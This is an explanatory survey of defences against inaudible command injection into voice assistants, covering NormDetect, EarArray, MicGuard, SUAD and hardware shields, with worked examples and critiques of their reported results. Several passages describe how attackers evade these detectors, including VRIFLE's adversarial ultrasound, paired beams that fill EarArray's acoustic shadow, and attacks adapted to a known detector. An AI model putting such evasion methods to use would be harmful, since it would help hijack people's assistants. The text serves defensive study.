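Anomaly detection needs no attack recordings for training. Researchers train a model only on normal audio, and the detector flags recordings that fit the model poorly.

Kokalj-Filipovic, Kasher and colleagues (2020) made a preliminary attempt at detection in *Detecting Acoustic BackDoor Transmission of Inaudible Messages Using Deep Learning*. They took short recordings of the words "wow" and "stop", along with 30 longer clips of men and women speaking. They played each one aloud and re-recorded it, then sent it by ultrasound from the same distance, so that background noise would not explain any difference. They trained neural networks on the ordinary re-recordings to distinguish the two words or identify the speaker's sex.

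The ultrasonic versions sounded the same as the ordinary ones when played back, but the networks classified them less accurately. Accuracy appeared to drop less for networks first trained as autoencoders, which compress their input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues proposed two warning signs: a recording to which the autoencoder assigns a low probability, and a classifier output spread unusually over the possible answers. They concluded only that the method deserved more research.

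### How NormDetect rebuilds a recording

Li and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DolphinAttack, published NormDetect in 2023. They found that attacks leave different patterns on different devices, while normal recordings have similar patterns of energy over time and frequency. They therefore trained NormDetect on the normal patterns and used no features or samples tied to a particular device.

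NormDetect starts from the spectrum of the recording, x, which describes how much energy lies at each frequency at each moment. A neural network compresses x into a much shorter list of numbers z, called an embedding. NormDetect compares z with a stock of standard embeddings learned from normal audio and replaces it with matching standard material m. From m it rebuilds a full spectrum x̂:

x → z → m → x̂

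The last step is to measure how far x̂ is from x. A common measure of this reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences:

error = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

Unlike a plain autoencoder, NormDetect replaces z with m. A plain autoencoder can sometimes rebuild an attack quite well, because z still contains information about the unusual parts of the spectrum. Replacing z removes that information, so NormDetect can rebuild the spectrum only from normal patterns, and the unusual parts of the attack show up as errors.

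The following invented example reduces the spectrum to four bands and skips the compression. The stored pattern is the closest normal match for both recordings.

| Frequency band | Stored normal pattern | Genuine command | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 Hz | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 50–500 Hz | 6 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 500–1,000 Hz | 3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Above 1,000 Hz | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

For the genuine command, the error is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.18. For the attack, it is 2.25 + 1.00 + 1.44 + 0.36 = 5.05, which is 28 times as large. Extra energy at low frequencies and missing energy at higher ones both add to the total, and the designer didn't have to choose a band in advance. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* describes NormDetect as a search for features that attack audio lacks, which corresponds to the missing energy in this example.

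A large error means only that a recording is unusual. A cough during a command or an unfamiliar room could also raise the error, and an attack that closely resembled normal speech would have a small one.

### Where to put the threshold

A detector of this kind blocks a command when its error exceeds a threshold, which can be set using only normal recordings. A designer could run 1,000 genuine commands through the model, sort their errors from lowest to highest, and put the threshold just above the 978th. The detector would then block 22 of the 1,000, a false rejection rate of 2.2%. Measuring how many attacks it would block still requires attack recordings, but only for testing.

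A designer cannot find the threshold that gives an equal error rate this way, because that also requires attack recordings, which nobody has for unknown attacks. If the threshold is set using one group of phones, a new phone with a noisier microphone may produce larger errors on all its genuine commands, and the detector would then block more of them than planned.

### The results on 24 devices

Li and colleagues tested NormDetect on 383,320 samples from 24 smart devices. It had an average equal error rate of 2.23% and an average AUC of 99.48%. This AUC means that when one attack sample and one benign sample were picked at random, the attack had the larger reconstruction error about 99.5% of the time.

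The collection contains roughly 16,000 samples per device, so chance affects the averages far less than it did in the 14-sample trial of 2017. For predicting performance on an untested phone, however, the relevant sample size is closer to 24, the number of devices, because thousands of recordings from one microphone are weak evidence about another. An average can also hide very poor detection on one device. If 23 devices had an equal error rate of 1% and the last had 30.5%, the average would still be 2.23%. A spread that wide is conceivable, given how unevenly LipRead performed when Ning and colleagues tested it on nine phones.

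Training on normal audio removes the need for attack samples from each phone, but the detector can still depend on the device because microphones also affect normal recordings. In the earlier example, phone B weakened the band from 500 to 1,000 Hz even in genuine speech. If no training recording resembled phone B's output, an anomaly detector could block the owner's genuine commands. NormDetect relies on normal audio being similar enough across devices to make this rare, and its low average error supports that assumption for the 24 devices tested.

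MicGuard gives the approach some independent support. Liu and colleagues trained it only on normal audio from public collections and reported an average AUC of 98% on 16 devices. They also tested laser and electromagnetic attacks, so the small difference between its AUC and NormDetect's does not show which detects ultrasonic attacks better.

*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* is less favourable to NormDetect, grouping it with detectors that it describes as sensitive to differences between microphones and therefore unstable. But Ning and colleagues rebuilt and tested only LipRead from that group. LipRead uses a fixed boundary, so its results don't show how well a model trained on normal audio works on a new phone.

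### What a 2.23% error rate means for a user

Suppose that a device uses the threshold at which both error rates are 2.23%, and that its owner gives 20 genuine commands a day. The expected number of wrongly blocked commands is

20 × 7 × 0.0223 ≈ 3.1 a week

or about 163 a year. If the errors are independent, at least one command fails on 36% of days. In practice they may cluster. If one person's voice or a noisy kitchen causes most of them, some households will have almost none and others far more than three a week, and repeating the command may not help.

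In a home that receives one hidden command a year, about 163 of 164 alarms would be false alarms triggered by the owner's speech. An owner who had never seen a true alarm might well switch the detector off.

Raising the threshold would reduce the interruptions. To block only one genuine command a month, the detector could reject no more than one in 600, or 0.17%. It would then miss more attacks, but neither the AUC nor the equal error rate shows how many more. Two detectors with the same equal error rate can miss very different numbers of attacks at that rejection rate.

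At the original threshold, 2.23% of attacks also get through, or about one in 45. An attacker whose commands nobody hears can keep trying, and if every attempt had an independent 2.23% chance, 31 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on the same phone from the same place are not independent, however, so they may all fail or all get through.

### Ultrasound that changes what the user says

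The recordings in these tests mostly contained complete commands or words sent by ultrasound. In 2024 Li, Zeng and colleagues described a different attack, VRIFLE. It uses ultrasound to add a disturbance to the recording while a user is speaking to an assistant, so that the recogniser transcribes the attacker's command instead of the user's. The user already expects the assistant to respond, so its lights and spoken reply arouse less suspicion.

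An ordinary ultrasonic command does not work well while the user is speaking. In a test with four phones, a commercial recogniser got 10.8% of characters wrong on average when it received the hidden command alone, and up to 96% when a recorded user spoke over the command. VRIFLE succeeds because its designers computed the disturbance against the recogniser's neural network, making it adversarial audio delivered by ultrasound. With "open the door" as the target, it worked in 88.7% of laboratory trials at 10 metres. But the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the recogniser and access to a recording device like the victim's.

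Li and colleagues tried six defences against VRIFLE, of which only LipRead was built to detect ultrasound. They rebuilt LipRead and report a detection accuracy of 45.07% on samples of the attack. If accuracy means the share of attacks flagged, more than half went undetected, even though they were not designed to evade LipRead. An adaptive attacker who kept LipRead's three features close to their values in normal speech reduced the accuracy to 30.55%.

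The disturbance still left extra power below 50 Hz, as theory predicts. But the disturbance hardly resembles speech and has no clear fundamental frequency for that power to follow, so the correlation was low. Its waveform was also nearly symmetrical, with a skew around 1.0, much like normal speech. Conventional ultrasonic attacks in the same test had a skew closer to 0.30. If Li and colleagues calculated skew by dividing peaks by troughs, as LipRead does, the troughs in the conventional attacks were about three times as deep as the peaks were high. Roy and colleagues had expected v² to push the peaks upwards, so the direction of this distortion may also depend on the device or the recording.

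The other five defences processed the audio without trying to detect an attack. Two of them show how much success an attacker can regain by adapting to the defence. Lowering the sampling rate to 40% of the original cut VRIFLE's success rate from 99.49% to 19.34%, but it rose back to 81.42% when the attackers allowed for this step in computing the disturbance. Lowering the sampling rate also raised the recogniser's character error rate on genuine speech from 11.23% to 35.04%. Keeping only frequencies from 50 to 3,000 Hz cut the attack's success rate to 12.47%, but it rose to 78.88% when the attackers prepared for the filter.

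NormDetect was not among the six, although four of VRIFLE's six designers had also built NormDetect. It is hard to infer from the LipRead result how well NormDetect would do. A recording of a VRIFLE attack contains the user's real voice, which should make the spectrum look more normal, and a disturbance with few properties of speech, which should make it look less normal. This mixture would be unlike anything in the training data of a classifier trained on complete ultrasonic commands, like the one from 2017.

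Li and colleagues expect that an adaptive attacker could also get past machine-learning detectors by including the detector in the computation that produces the disturbance. They did not test this, but it is plausible for a detector like NormDetect. An attacker with a copy of the model could calculate the reconstruction error and adjust the disturbance to reduce it, much as Li and colleagues did with LipRead's features. In simulation, a single disturbance replaced the content of 18,956 utterances that its designers had not used to compute it, but they expect that an additional constraint would make it work on fewer of the things a user might say.

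## How EarArray compares microphones to detect ultrasound

EarArray, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, compares recordings of the same command from several microphones on one device, whereas LipRead and NormDetect each judge a command from a single recording. A spoken command reaches all the microphones at roughly the same strength, but ultrasound is much stronger on the side facing the transmitter. When each microphone shifts the hidden command down to speech frequencies, the recordings keep this difference. Because the difference comes from how the sound travelled, it should vary less between phone models than the distortion that LipRead measures.

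### Why ultrasound arrives unevenly

Sound spreads out as it travels, so a more distant microphone picks up a weaker signal. This loss is the same at every frequency, so it does not by itself distinguish ultrasound from speech.

Air also absorbs sound by turning some of its energy into heat, and it absorbs high frequencies faster. If E(d) is the amplitude at distance d from the source, then after a further distance Δd it is

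E(d + Δd) = E(d)·e^(−a·Δd), with a = a₀·ωⁿ

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, and a₀ and n are constants that depend on the medium. The exponent n lies between 0 and 2. Zhang and colleagues assume that absorption grows with the square of the frequency, so n = 2. The coefficient a is then 40² = 1,600 times as large at 40 kHz as at 1 kHz.

That ratio may make little practical difference over the short gap between two microphones. Zhang and colleagues give no value for a₀, but if a 40 kHz sound lost 1% of its amplitude over 10 centimetres, the width of their larger prototype, a 1 kHz sound would lose 1% ÷ 1,600, or about 0.0006%. Neither loss would be noticeable in an ordinary room.

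Most of the difference must therefore come from the body of the device. Sound bends easily around objects smaller than its wavelength, but larger objects block much of it. Sound travels at 343 metres per second, so a 1 kHz sound has a wavelength of 34 centimetres and bends around a 10-centimetre speaker. A 40 kHz sound has a wavelength of 0.86 centimetres, so little of it reaches the far side. In a short summary of the project, Zhang and Ji also attribute the differences mainly to the surface of the device.

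The amplitude of the command a microphone records is proportional to the square of the ultrasonic amplitude it receives, which increases the difference between microphones. A microphone that receives half the ultrasonic amplitude of another records the command at only a quarter of the amplitude.

Zhang and colleagues first simulated sound reaching a cylinder the size of a smart speaker. At 25 kHz, nearly all the energy was on the side facing the source. At 500 Hz, the energy was nearly even around the cylinder. They then built a similar cylinder with five microphones and measured how much the received power varied between them. With the source 30 centimetres away, the variance was 0.17 to 0.5 for a 500 Hz tone and 0.65 to 1 for the same tone sent on a 25 kHz carrier. At greater distances, the ranges were 0.15 to 0.62 and 0.57 to 1. These overlap slightly, so classifying signals by a single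 variance threshold would produce some errors.

### From several recordings to one decision

EarArray first filters each microphone's recording to keep only 50 to 2,000 Hz, where most speech energy lies. This removes the low-frequency trace that LipRead needs, so the two detectors rely on different evidence. EarArray then cuts the recordings into overlapping 0.4-second windows, uses the loudest microphone to decide which windows contain speech, and discards the rest.

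For each remaining window, EarArray computes a power spectrum for every microphone, which shows how the power divides among the frequencies. It then adds up the power from 50 to 2,000 Hz to get each microphone's band power. The invented values below show band power relative to the loudest microphone.

| Microphone | Spoken command | Ultrasonic command |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the source | 1.00 | 1.00 |
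| Left side | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Right side | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Far side | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Top | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The first feature is the range, which is the highest band power minus the lowest. It is 0.20 for the spoken command and 0.98 for the ultrasonic one. The second is the standard deviation of all five values, which is 0.06 for the spoken command and 0.33 for the ultrasonic one.

The third feature is the correlation between the spectra of the two microphones whose power differs most. For a spoken command, both spectra should have the same shape. For an ultrasonic command, the microphone on the far side may pick up so little of the voice that background noise determines its spectrum, and the correlation falls. Zhang and colleagues compare spectra instead of waveforms because sound reaches the microphones at slightly different times, which would lower the correlation between waveforms even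 for a spoken command. They designed all three features not to depend on timing, although Ning and colleagues later described EarArray as a detector of timing differences.

A support vector machine, also used in the small DolphinAttack trial, then separates the two groups. Unlike NormDetect, it needs examples of attacks for training, which Zhang and colleagues recorded on their own prototypes at several carrier frequencies and from several positions.

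### Tests on two prototypes

Commercial phones and speakers do not let outside software record each microphone separately, so Zhang and colleagues built two stand-ins to test EarArray. One was a cylinder 15 centimetres tall with one microphone on top and four around the side, just below the rim. The other was a block the size of a phone, with microphones on the top, back and bottom.

Twenty-five volunteers spoke five commands, such as "Turn on airplane mode", while four phones recorded them, producing 500 samples. The researchers played these samples to the prototypes through a small Bluetooth loudspeaker as genuine commands, and through ultrasonic transmitters as attacks. Most tests took place in an office with background noise of about 55 decibels. Nobody spoke directly to the prototypes, so the tests did not measure how evenly a live voice reaches the microphones.

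EarArray classified about 99% of samples correctly. For each of the five commands, it caught between 98.4% and 100% of attacks and accepted a similar share of genuine samples. Accuracy was highest, at 99.14%, with a 40 kHz carrier, which fits the theory that higher frequencies cast a deeper shadow. On the phone-sized block, accuracy stayed above 96.8% at a distance of 90 centimetres. It was lowest when the source was at an angle where the three microphones received similar amounts of ultrasound.

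Distance made little difference to detection between 30 centimetres and 3 metres. At 3 metres the ultrasound was too weak for the attack to succeed, so the researchers did not test longer distances. Their transmitters were limited to 1 watt, so the results do not cover stronger equipment, such as Roy and colleagues used at 7.6 metres. In theory the shadow remains at long range, because it depends on the device and the wavelength.

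The direction of the source also had little effect on the cylinder's results. At two angles, EarArray wrongly blocked slightly more genuine commands, which Zhang and colleagues traced to one microphone that was less sensitive than the others. This weakens their claim that microphone hardware does not affect the method. Microphones can differ from phone to phone, but those within one device must match, or software must correct for the mismatch.

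Loud background noise, including recorded street noise at 75 to 85 decibels, caused EarArray to miss slightly more attacks but not to block more genuine commands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high-frequency sounds in the noise made the sound field uneven, but that should have caused false alarms instead. More likely, the noise reached all the microphones and partly filled in the shadow, making the attack look more like speech.

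Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they separated training recordings from test recordings. If overlapping windows from one command ended up in both sets, the reported accuracy is too high. They also appear to count each window as a separate sample, and they do not state how a device should combine a command's windows. Suppose that a command fills five windows and that EarArray wrongly flags 1% of genuine windows, independently of one another. A device that blocks a command after one flagged window would reject 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of genuine commands. A device that required three flagged windows would reject about one in 100,000, but it would also block an attack only after three flags.

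### Finding the attacker's direction

Smart speakers normally locate a voice by comparing when it reaches different microphones. This works poorly for ultrasound because the signal at microphones on the far side of the device is too weak for its arrival time to be measured. EarArray instead uses the microphone with the strongest signal to estimate which of four directions the attack is coming from. The owner could then check for a window or thin wall in that direction.

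Zhang and colleagues tested this from 12 positions around the cylinder, 60 centimetres away. EarArray chose the correct quarter of the circle in every trial for three of the quarters and in 97.89% of trials for the fourth, where the less sensitive microphone again caused errors. The average of the four is about 99.5%, although the paper quotes the worst quarter's 97.89% as the overall accuracy.

### Two beams from opposite sides

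Roy and colleagues had tried a similar test in 2018, before they settled on LipRead. They used the steepest change in amplitude between pairs of microphones about 7.3 centimetres apart, as in an Amazon Echo or Google Home. The test reliably separated ultrasonic commands from speech until they aimed two roughly synchronised ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite directions. Each beam filled in the acoustic shadow left by the other, so the difference between microphones fell to the level of ordinary speech. Alexa still carried out the command, treating the second beam as an echo of the first. They abandoned the test because they could imagine two attackers doing this from opposite sides of a house.

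Suppose that a second beam of equal strength is added to the earlier invented table, arriving from the far side, and that the powers add. The facing and far microphones now have a band power of 1.02, the sides have 0.60 and 0.56, and the top has 0.80. Relative to the loudest microphone, the range falls from 0.98 to about 0.45. This is much closer to the spoken command's 0.20, although the side microphones still show some unevenness. In a real room the pattern would be less regular, because the two waves can strengthen or cancel each other at each microphone.

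Zhang and colleagues ran their own version of this attack with one transmitter 60 centimetres from the cylinder and a second on the opposite side, at distances from 20 to 100 centimetres. EarArray did worst when both were 60 centimetres away. Its accuracy fell to 91.1%, and it caught 85.7% of the attack samples.

This partly answers the objection. EarArray still caught most of the samples, probably because it had microphones on four sides of a solid body and two beams could not reach all of them equally. But the test used one fixed arrangement, and the researchers do not report adjusting the beams to find the settings that EarArray handled worst, as an adaptive attacker would. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning each microphone's membrane away from its opening, so that ultrasound weakens before it reaches the membrane. They left this for later work, and it would give up EarArray's main practical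 advantage of needing no hardware changes.

Other ways of evening out the sound were less effective. When the researchers hid the transmitter behind an object the size of the speaker, accuracy never fell below 97.7%. When they placed the speaker near a corner, where the walls reflect ultrasound onto its far side, accuracy was between 97.8% and 100%.

### Which devices could use it

EarArray needs at least three microphones, so it can't work on the Google Home, the Galaxy Note8 or the Huawei P40 Pro, which Zhang and colleagues list as having two each. In the MicGuard paper, Liu and colleagues also consider array-based methods unsuitable for simpler equipment that has no microphone array, such as sound sensors. Roy and colleagues exclude phones in general, but most of the phones on Zhang and colleagues' 2021 list have three or four microphones on different sides.

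Smart speakers have more microphones but a less suitable layout. The Amazon Echo on the list has seven, all on its flat top, where the speaker's body blocks little of the sound passing between them. Only one of the cylinder's five microphones was on top, so the cylinder's results may not apply to an Echo. Zhang and colleagues advise manufacturers to place microphones on different faces, which would help future speakers but not those already in people's homes.

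Even a device with a suitable microphone layout needs its manufacturer's cooperation to run EarArray. Siri and similar assistants can use several microphones at once, but in 2021 iPhone apps could record at most stereo sound, and on the iPhone XS they could do so only when recording video. Access was still limited in 2025, when Ning and colleagues listed the Echo, HomePod, Xiaomi and Huawei speaker ranges as closed to outside software that needs the audio.

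### Attacks that reach every microphone

An obfuscated command, an altered song or a recording of the owner is audible, so it bends around the device as speech does and reaches every microphone at similar strength. EarArray therefore accepts it. It also learned to accept such sound in training, because all the "genuine" commands were played through a loudspeaker, as in the DolphinAttack trial. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a microphone array for a different task, telling a live person from a loudspeaker.

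Zhang and colleagues expect EarArray to detect laser attacks, because a narrow beam produces a signal in only one microphone, but they did not test this. They also did not test ultrasound sent through a tabletop, as in *SUAD*. That signal reaches the device from below and may produce a different pattern of strengths across the microphones.

VRIFLE, published three years after EarArray, could be harder to detect because it works while the owner is speaking, and every microphone also records the owner's voice at similar strength. The louder the owner speaks, the less VRIFLE's disturbance changes the balance between microphones. VRIFLE's designers tested it against six defences but not EarArray, so how much the owner's speech helps an attacker is unknown.

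## Detecting or blocking injected signals with MicGuard, SUAD and changed hardware

EarArray would work best if manufacturers placed microphones on several faces of a device. Manufacturers could also change the hardware to try to keep ultrasound from turning into speech. The DolphinAttack paper by Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways to do this: a microphone that suppresses ultrasound, and a circuit that subtracts the injected command.

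### What made the iPhone 6 Plus resistant

Most MEMS microphones in mobile devices respond to frequencies above 20 kHz. Zhang and colleagues cited the iPhone 6 Plus as a better design because their attack barely worked on it, but did not explain why. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, found an explanation that has little to do with suppressing ultrasound.

Xia and colleagues played an 18 kHz tone to an iPhone 6 Plus and an iPhone X, raising the level from 60 to 130 decibels. The iPhone X began to distort the tone at 73 decibels, whereas the output of the iPhone 6 Plus stayed proportional to the input up to 115. A typical attack signal of 75 to 80 decibels therefore produces a command on the iPhone X and almost nothing on the iPhone 6 Plus. The researchers attribute this to the iPhone 6 Plus's low-gain amplifier, which keeps the voltage far below the level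 where distortion starts.

Low gain also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's speech. The researchers played "Hey Siri, turn down the volume" at 40 decibels, the level of a soft voice, and measured how often each phone activated and how often it recognized the command.

| Distance | iPhone 6 Plus woke | iPhone 6 Plus understood | iPhone X and XR, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 10% | 0% | 100% |
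| 30 cm | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 cm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Few manufacturers would accept a loss of gain. A filter that removes ultrasound before the amplifier would preserve the gain, but Ning and colleagues point out that built-in microphones are usually closed chips and that circuits differ widely between devices. Each device would therefore need its own expensive redesign. A filter outside the microphone would need an extra sensor and its own power supply.

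### Subtracting the command, or listening for ultrasound

The second proposal leaves the microphone as it is and adds a module ahead of the low-pass filter, where the ultrasound is still present. At that point the A₁ term of the signal is A₁·(1 + v)·cos(2πft). If the module multiplies this by cos(2πft) and keeps the low frequencies, it gets

½·A₁ + ½·A₁·v

The module has a clean copy of the hidden command v. The nonlinearity has put another copy, A₂·v, into the recording, so the module scales its own copy to the same size and subtracts it. A genuine command should pass unharmed, because ultrasonic noise in a room is unrelated to what a person is saying.

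The correct scale depends on A₂/A₁, which varies between microphones and carrier frequencies. A 10% error in the scale would leave a tenth of the command's amplitude in the recording, and the v² term would remain even if the scale were exact. Zhang and colleagues report no test of the module.

In 2019, He and colleagues built a different cancelling system that uses extra ultrasonic transmitters to send out a signal neutralising the attack. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* rates cancellation as more effective than detection, but describes the equipment as bulky and short in range.

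A third option is an extra ultrasound microphone, which Roy and colleagues mentioned before choosing a software defence. It would have to sample more than 80,000 times a second to record a 40 kHz carrier, so the device would also need a faster digitiser. The microphone would not detect a laser or an electromagnetic signal, since neither puts ultrasound in the air.

No software update can add any of these parts to a phone or speaker that somebody already owns. MetaGuardian, the acoustic shield by Ning and colleagues, gets around this because it is a 3D-printed resin attachment that sits over the microphone opening. It contains small cavities that absorb sound near one frequency,

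f₀ = c / (4·(h + r))

where c is the speed of sound, h the depth of the cavity and r the radius of its neck. For 25 kHz, h + r is about 3.4 millimetres. One cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 of them. Placed 0.1 millimetres apart, however, the cavities influence each other and their bands widen, and three are enough. The resin is opaque, so it also stops lasers. The shield gives no alarm, and the owner has to fit a version that matches the device.

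### Why lasers and radio waves need another detector

LipRead probably misses laser commands because they need not contain v², the squared voice signal it detects. EarArray relies on the acoustic shadow of ultrasound, which neither light nor an electromagnetic signal produces.

EarArray might still detect a narrow laser beam that hits only one microphone, but Sugawara and colleagues warned that an attacker could use several lasers or a wide beam to hit every microphone at once.

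Ali, Khuttan and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks*, looked for signs of laser injection in a single recording. They found that laser commands had stronger low frequencies and weaker high ones than spoken commands, and lacked the echo that a room adds to a voice. Their detector splits a recording into frequency bands, measures the spread, lopsidedness and peakedness of the values in each band, and passes these measurements to a support vector machine.

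Nineteen people read five commands to a kit version of a Google smart speaker, and the researchers injected the same 95 recordings by laser. The detector classified 98% of the test recordings correctly when the training and test sets shared speakers, and 100% when they did not. The strictest test used new speakers and new sentences, which left only about 20 recordings, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 83%. When Ali and colleagues tested one-second pieces instead of whole recordings, accuracy fell to 76–80%. The results are encouraging, but they come from one type of device and one cheap laser, and the detector covers only laser attacks.

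### The carrier as a straight line in the recording

MicGuard covers ultrasound, lasers and electromagnetic injection with one program. Liu and colleagues wanted it to work without extra hardware, attack recordings for training or recordings from the device it protects. They found two marks that several kinds of injection leave.

The first is a trace of the carrier. A low-pass filter weakens high frequencies gradually, so part of a strong ultrasonic carrier can get through to the digitiser. The digitiser, which takes f_s samples a second, then records it as a lower frequency:

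f_recorded = |f − m·f_s|

where m is the whole number that brings the result below f_s/2. With a carrier at 32 kHz and 48,000 samples a second, m is 1 and the recorded frequency is |32 − 48| = 16 kHz. On a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each frequency changes over time, this appears as a straight horizontal line from start to finish. Liu and colleagues saw such a line at exactly 16 kHz on an iPhone XR and two voice recorders, but not on an iPhone 6s.

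Some laser attacks leave the same mark. A cheap laser driver can only switch the beam on and off, so the attacker encodes the command in rapid pulses, and the microphone records the pulse frequency. A more expensive driver varies the brightness smoothly and doesn't leave this mark. Electromagnetic attacks don't leave it either, because their carrier never becomes a vibration in the microphone.

To find the line, MicGuard compares each frequency row of the spectrogram with a perfectly constant row, then checks that the best match has a slope close to zero. The researchers call this comparison a correlation, but an ordinary correlation coefficient is undefined for a constant row. They presumably used a related score, such as the sum of the row's values divided by the largest sum that a row with the same total energy could have. A steady row of 5, 5, 5, 5 would then score 20/20 = 1, while a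 row of 0, 10, 0, 0 would score 10/20 = 0.5. Speech scores low because it changes constantly. A real steady tone would trigger the check, so Liu and colleagues suggest letting users turn the check off when recording one.

### Spectral chaos

The second mark is disorder in the spectrum, which Liu and colleagues call spectral chaos. Microphone circuits are built for audible sound, so injecting a command with ultrasound, light or radio waves also produces unwanted harmonics and stray energy.

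MicGuard measures the disorder as entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the power at each frequency, the entropy is

H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + p₂·log₂ p₂ + …)

If one of four frequencies holds 97% of the power and the others hold 1% each, the entropy H is about 0.24. If each holds 25%, H is 2, the maximum for four frequencies. A vowel has low entropy because its power is concentrated in a few harmonics, while energy scattered over the spectrum raises entropy. In a first comparison, which used a related measure, ordinary recordings averaged 0.08 and the three kinds of attack averaged between 0.36 and 0.61.

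MicGuard computes the entropy separately for small patches of the spectrogram and assembles the results into a map, because one number for the whole recording would not show where the disorder is. A neural network trained on photographs turns the map into a list of features. A second network, trained only on normal speech, transforms the features so that those of normal recordings lie close together. MicGuard stores the average and usual variation of these transformed features, then measures how far a new recording is from the average in units of that variation. For example, if a feature averages 2.0, a value of 2.5 is five units away when the feature usually varies by 0.1, but only half a unit away when it usually varies by 1. MicGuard classifies a recording as an attack if its total distance from the average is too large.

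The researchers trained the model only on normal speech, using 2,438 recordings from LibriSpeech, a public collection of people reading English aloud. However, they had already used attack recordings to choose what the model measures. They compared three kinds of entropy and picked the one that best separated attacks from normal audio.

### MicGuard's results

Liu and colleagues tested MicGuard on six phones, two tablets, four recorders and four bare microphone sensors. They collected 333,655 attack samples, and 31,844 genuine samples from 20 people who spoke directly to the devices. In a quiet office, with the attacker's equipment 15 centimetres away, the AUC was between 97.3% and 99.6% for every device, attack and power level, and averaged 98.8%. The lowest value came from a bare sensor that sometimes produced loud noise.

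In a separate comparison of design choices, the full system let through 0.60% of attacks and blocked 0.90% of genuine samples. At that rate, an owner who gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly blocked every five or six days. The system's accuracy of 99.37% is less informative, because the collection has ten attack samples for every genuine one, so a program that blocked everything would be 91% accurate. When the researchers replaced the entropy map with an ordinary spectrum, the system let through 23% of attacks and blocked 32% of genuine samples, so most of its performance depends on the entropy map.

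The carrier check adds only about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Its main benefit is speed. Recordings with an obvious line skip the neural networks, so the average processing time on a desktop graphics card fell from 91 to 55 milliseconds. The check has to run on the original recording, because the test samples' rate of 16,000 samples a second preserves nothing above 8 kHz and would lose a line at 16 kHz.

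Noise reduced performance moderately, with the average AUC falling to 95.9% when other people's speech played at 70 decibels. Liu and colleagues suggest that added noise resembles chaos and leads the program to block genuine commands. This is a weakness of the whole idea, since the noise in a busy kitchen also spreads energy across the spectrum. However, MicGuard recognised injected noise, which LipRead cannot detect, with an AUC above 99%.

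In tests, MicGuard missed an average of 0.11% of attacks, with ultrasound and laser equipment up to 60 centimetres away and electromagnetic equipment up to 12 centimetres away. Laser commands have worked from 110 metres, but nobody knows whether MicGuard would detect them at that distance.

Liu and colleagues did not test MicGuard against an attacker who knows how it works. They accept that someone could compute a signal designed to fool its neural network, but expect the attempt to fail because injection always leaves disorder behind. Li and colleagues, who built VRIFLE, expected such attempts to succeed against machine-learning detectors in general. Even if injection always leaves some disorder, MicGuard flags it only when it exceeds a threshold. MicGuard does not cover replayed speech or other audible attacks, and its designers suggest running a liveness check after it.

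### How the SUAD defence spoils a hidden command

*SUAD* objects that the assistant may already have acted by the time MicGuard or a similar detector raises an alarm. Whether this happens depends on how the device is programmed, because MicGuard needs about 231 milliseconds on a Huawei P40 and an assistant could wait that long before carrying out a command. *SUAD* also objects to disabling the assistant after an alarm, as do Ning and colleagues.

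The SUAD defence does not try to detect anything. The phone's own loudspeaker continuously plays a faint signal at around 18 kHz, which is meant to ruin hidden commands and leave spoken ones alone. It relies on the same nonlinearity as the attack. Let the attack be (1 + v)·cos(2πft), and let the phone add δ·cos(2πgt), where g is 18 kHz and δ is a small, specially computed disturbance. Squaring the sum and keeping the low frequencies gives

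½·(1 + v)² + (1 + v)·δ·cos(2π(f − g)t) + ½·δ²

The first term is the hidden command, and the second is the disturbance, which the attacker's carrier has shifted down to f − g. If δ is 0.1, the second term is about 0.1 and the third only 0.005. When nobody is attacking, there is no second term, and only the third, which is 20 times weaker than the second would be, interferes with the owner's voice. The 18 kHz signal lies far above the frequencies a recogniser uses.

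The defender doesn't know when an attack will begin or which carrier it will use. A disturbance tuned to the first syllable of "Hi Siri" might fail if the command started half a second later. The researchers therefore play the disturbance in a loop and compute it for many starting points. They pad the recordings to equal length and rotate them, so that "Hi Siri" may become "Siri Hi", and require the disturbance to work on each version.

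SUAD deals with the unknown carrier in a similar way. During training, a simulated microphone receives each command on several carriers along with the disturbance, δ, and a speech recogniser transcribes the result. The program then adjusts δ, within a fixed limit on loudness, until the recogniser gets more than 70% of the characters wrong. This method uses adversarial audio against the attacker, and the defender has the easier task because any wrong transcript is enough.

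### Tests of the SUAD defence

The researchers tested the defence on phones against three ultrasonic attacks: DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack, which sends ultrasound through a tabletop, and their own improved tabletop attack. They used each attack to try to wake the assistant from 50 centimetres away. The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts for every attack, and changing the delay between attack and disturbance made little difference.

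SUAD also blocked more than 98% of attempts at every carrier frequency tested, with 100 attempts at each, and did slightly better at higher frequencies. The square law does not predict this improvement, because a 21 kHz carrier shifts the disturbance to 3 kHz, in the middle of the speech range, but a 40 kHz carrier would shift it to 22 kHz, where it could not disturb a recogniser. *SUAD* attributes the improvement to the tabletop, which distorts low-frequency ultrasound less and so delivers a clearer command. That may be right for the tabletop attacks, but it does not cover ultrasound that travels through air.

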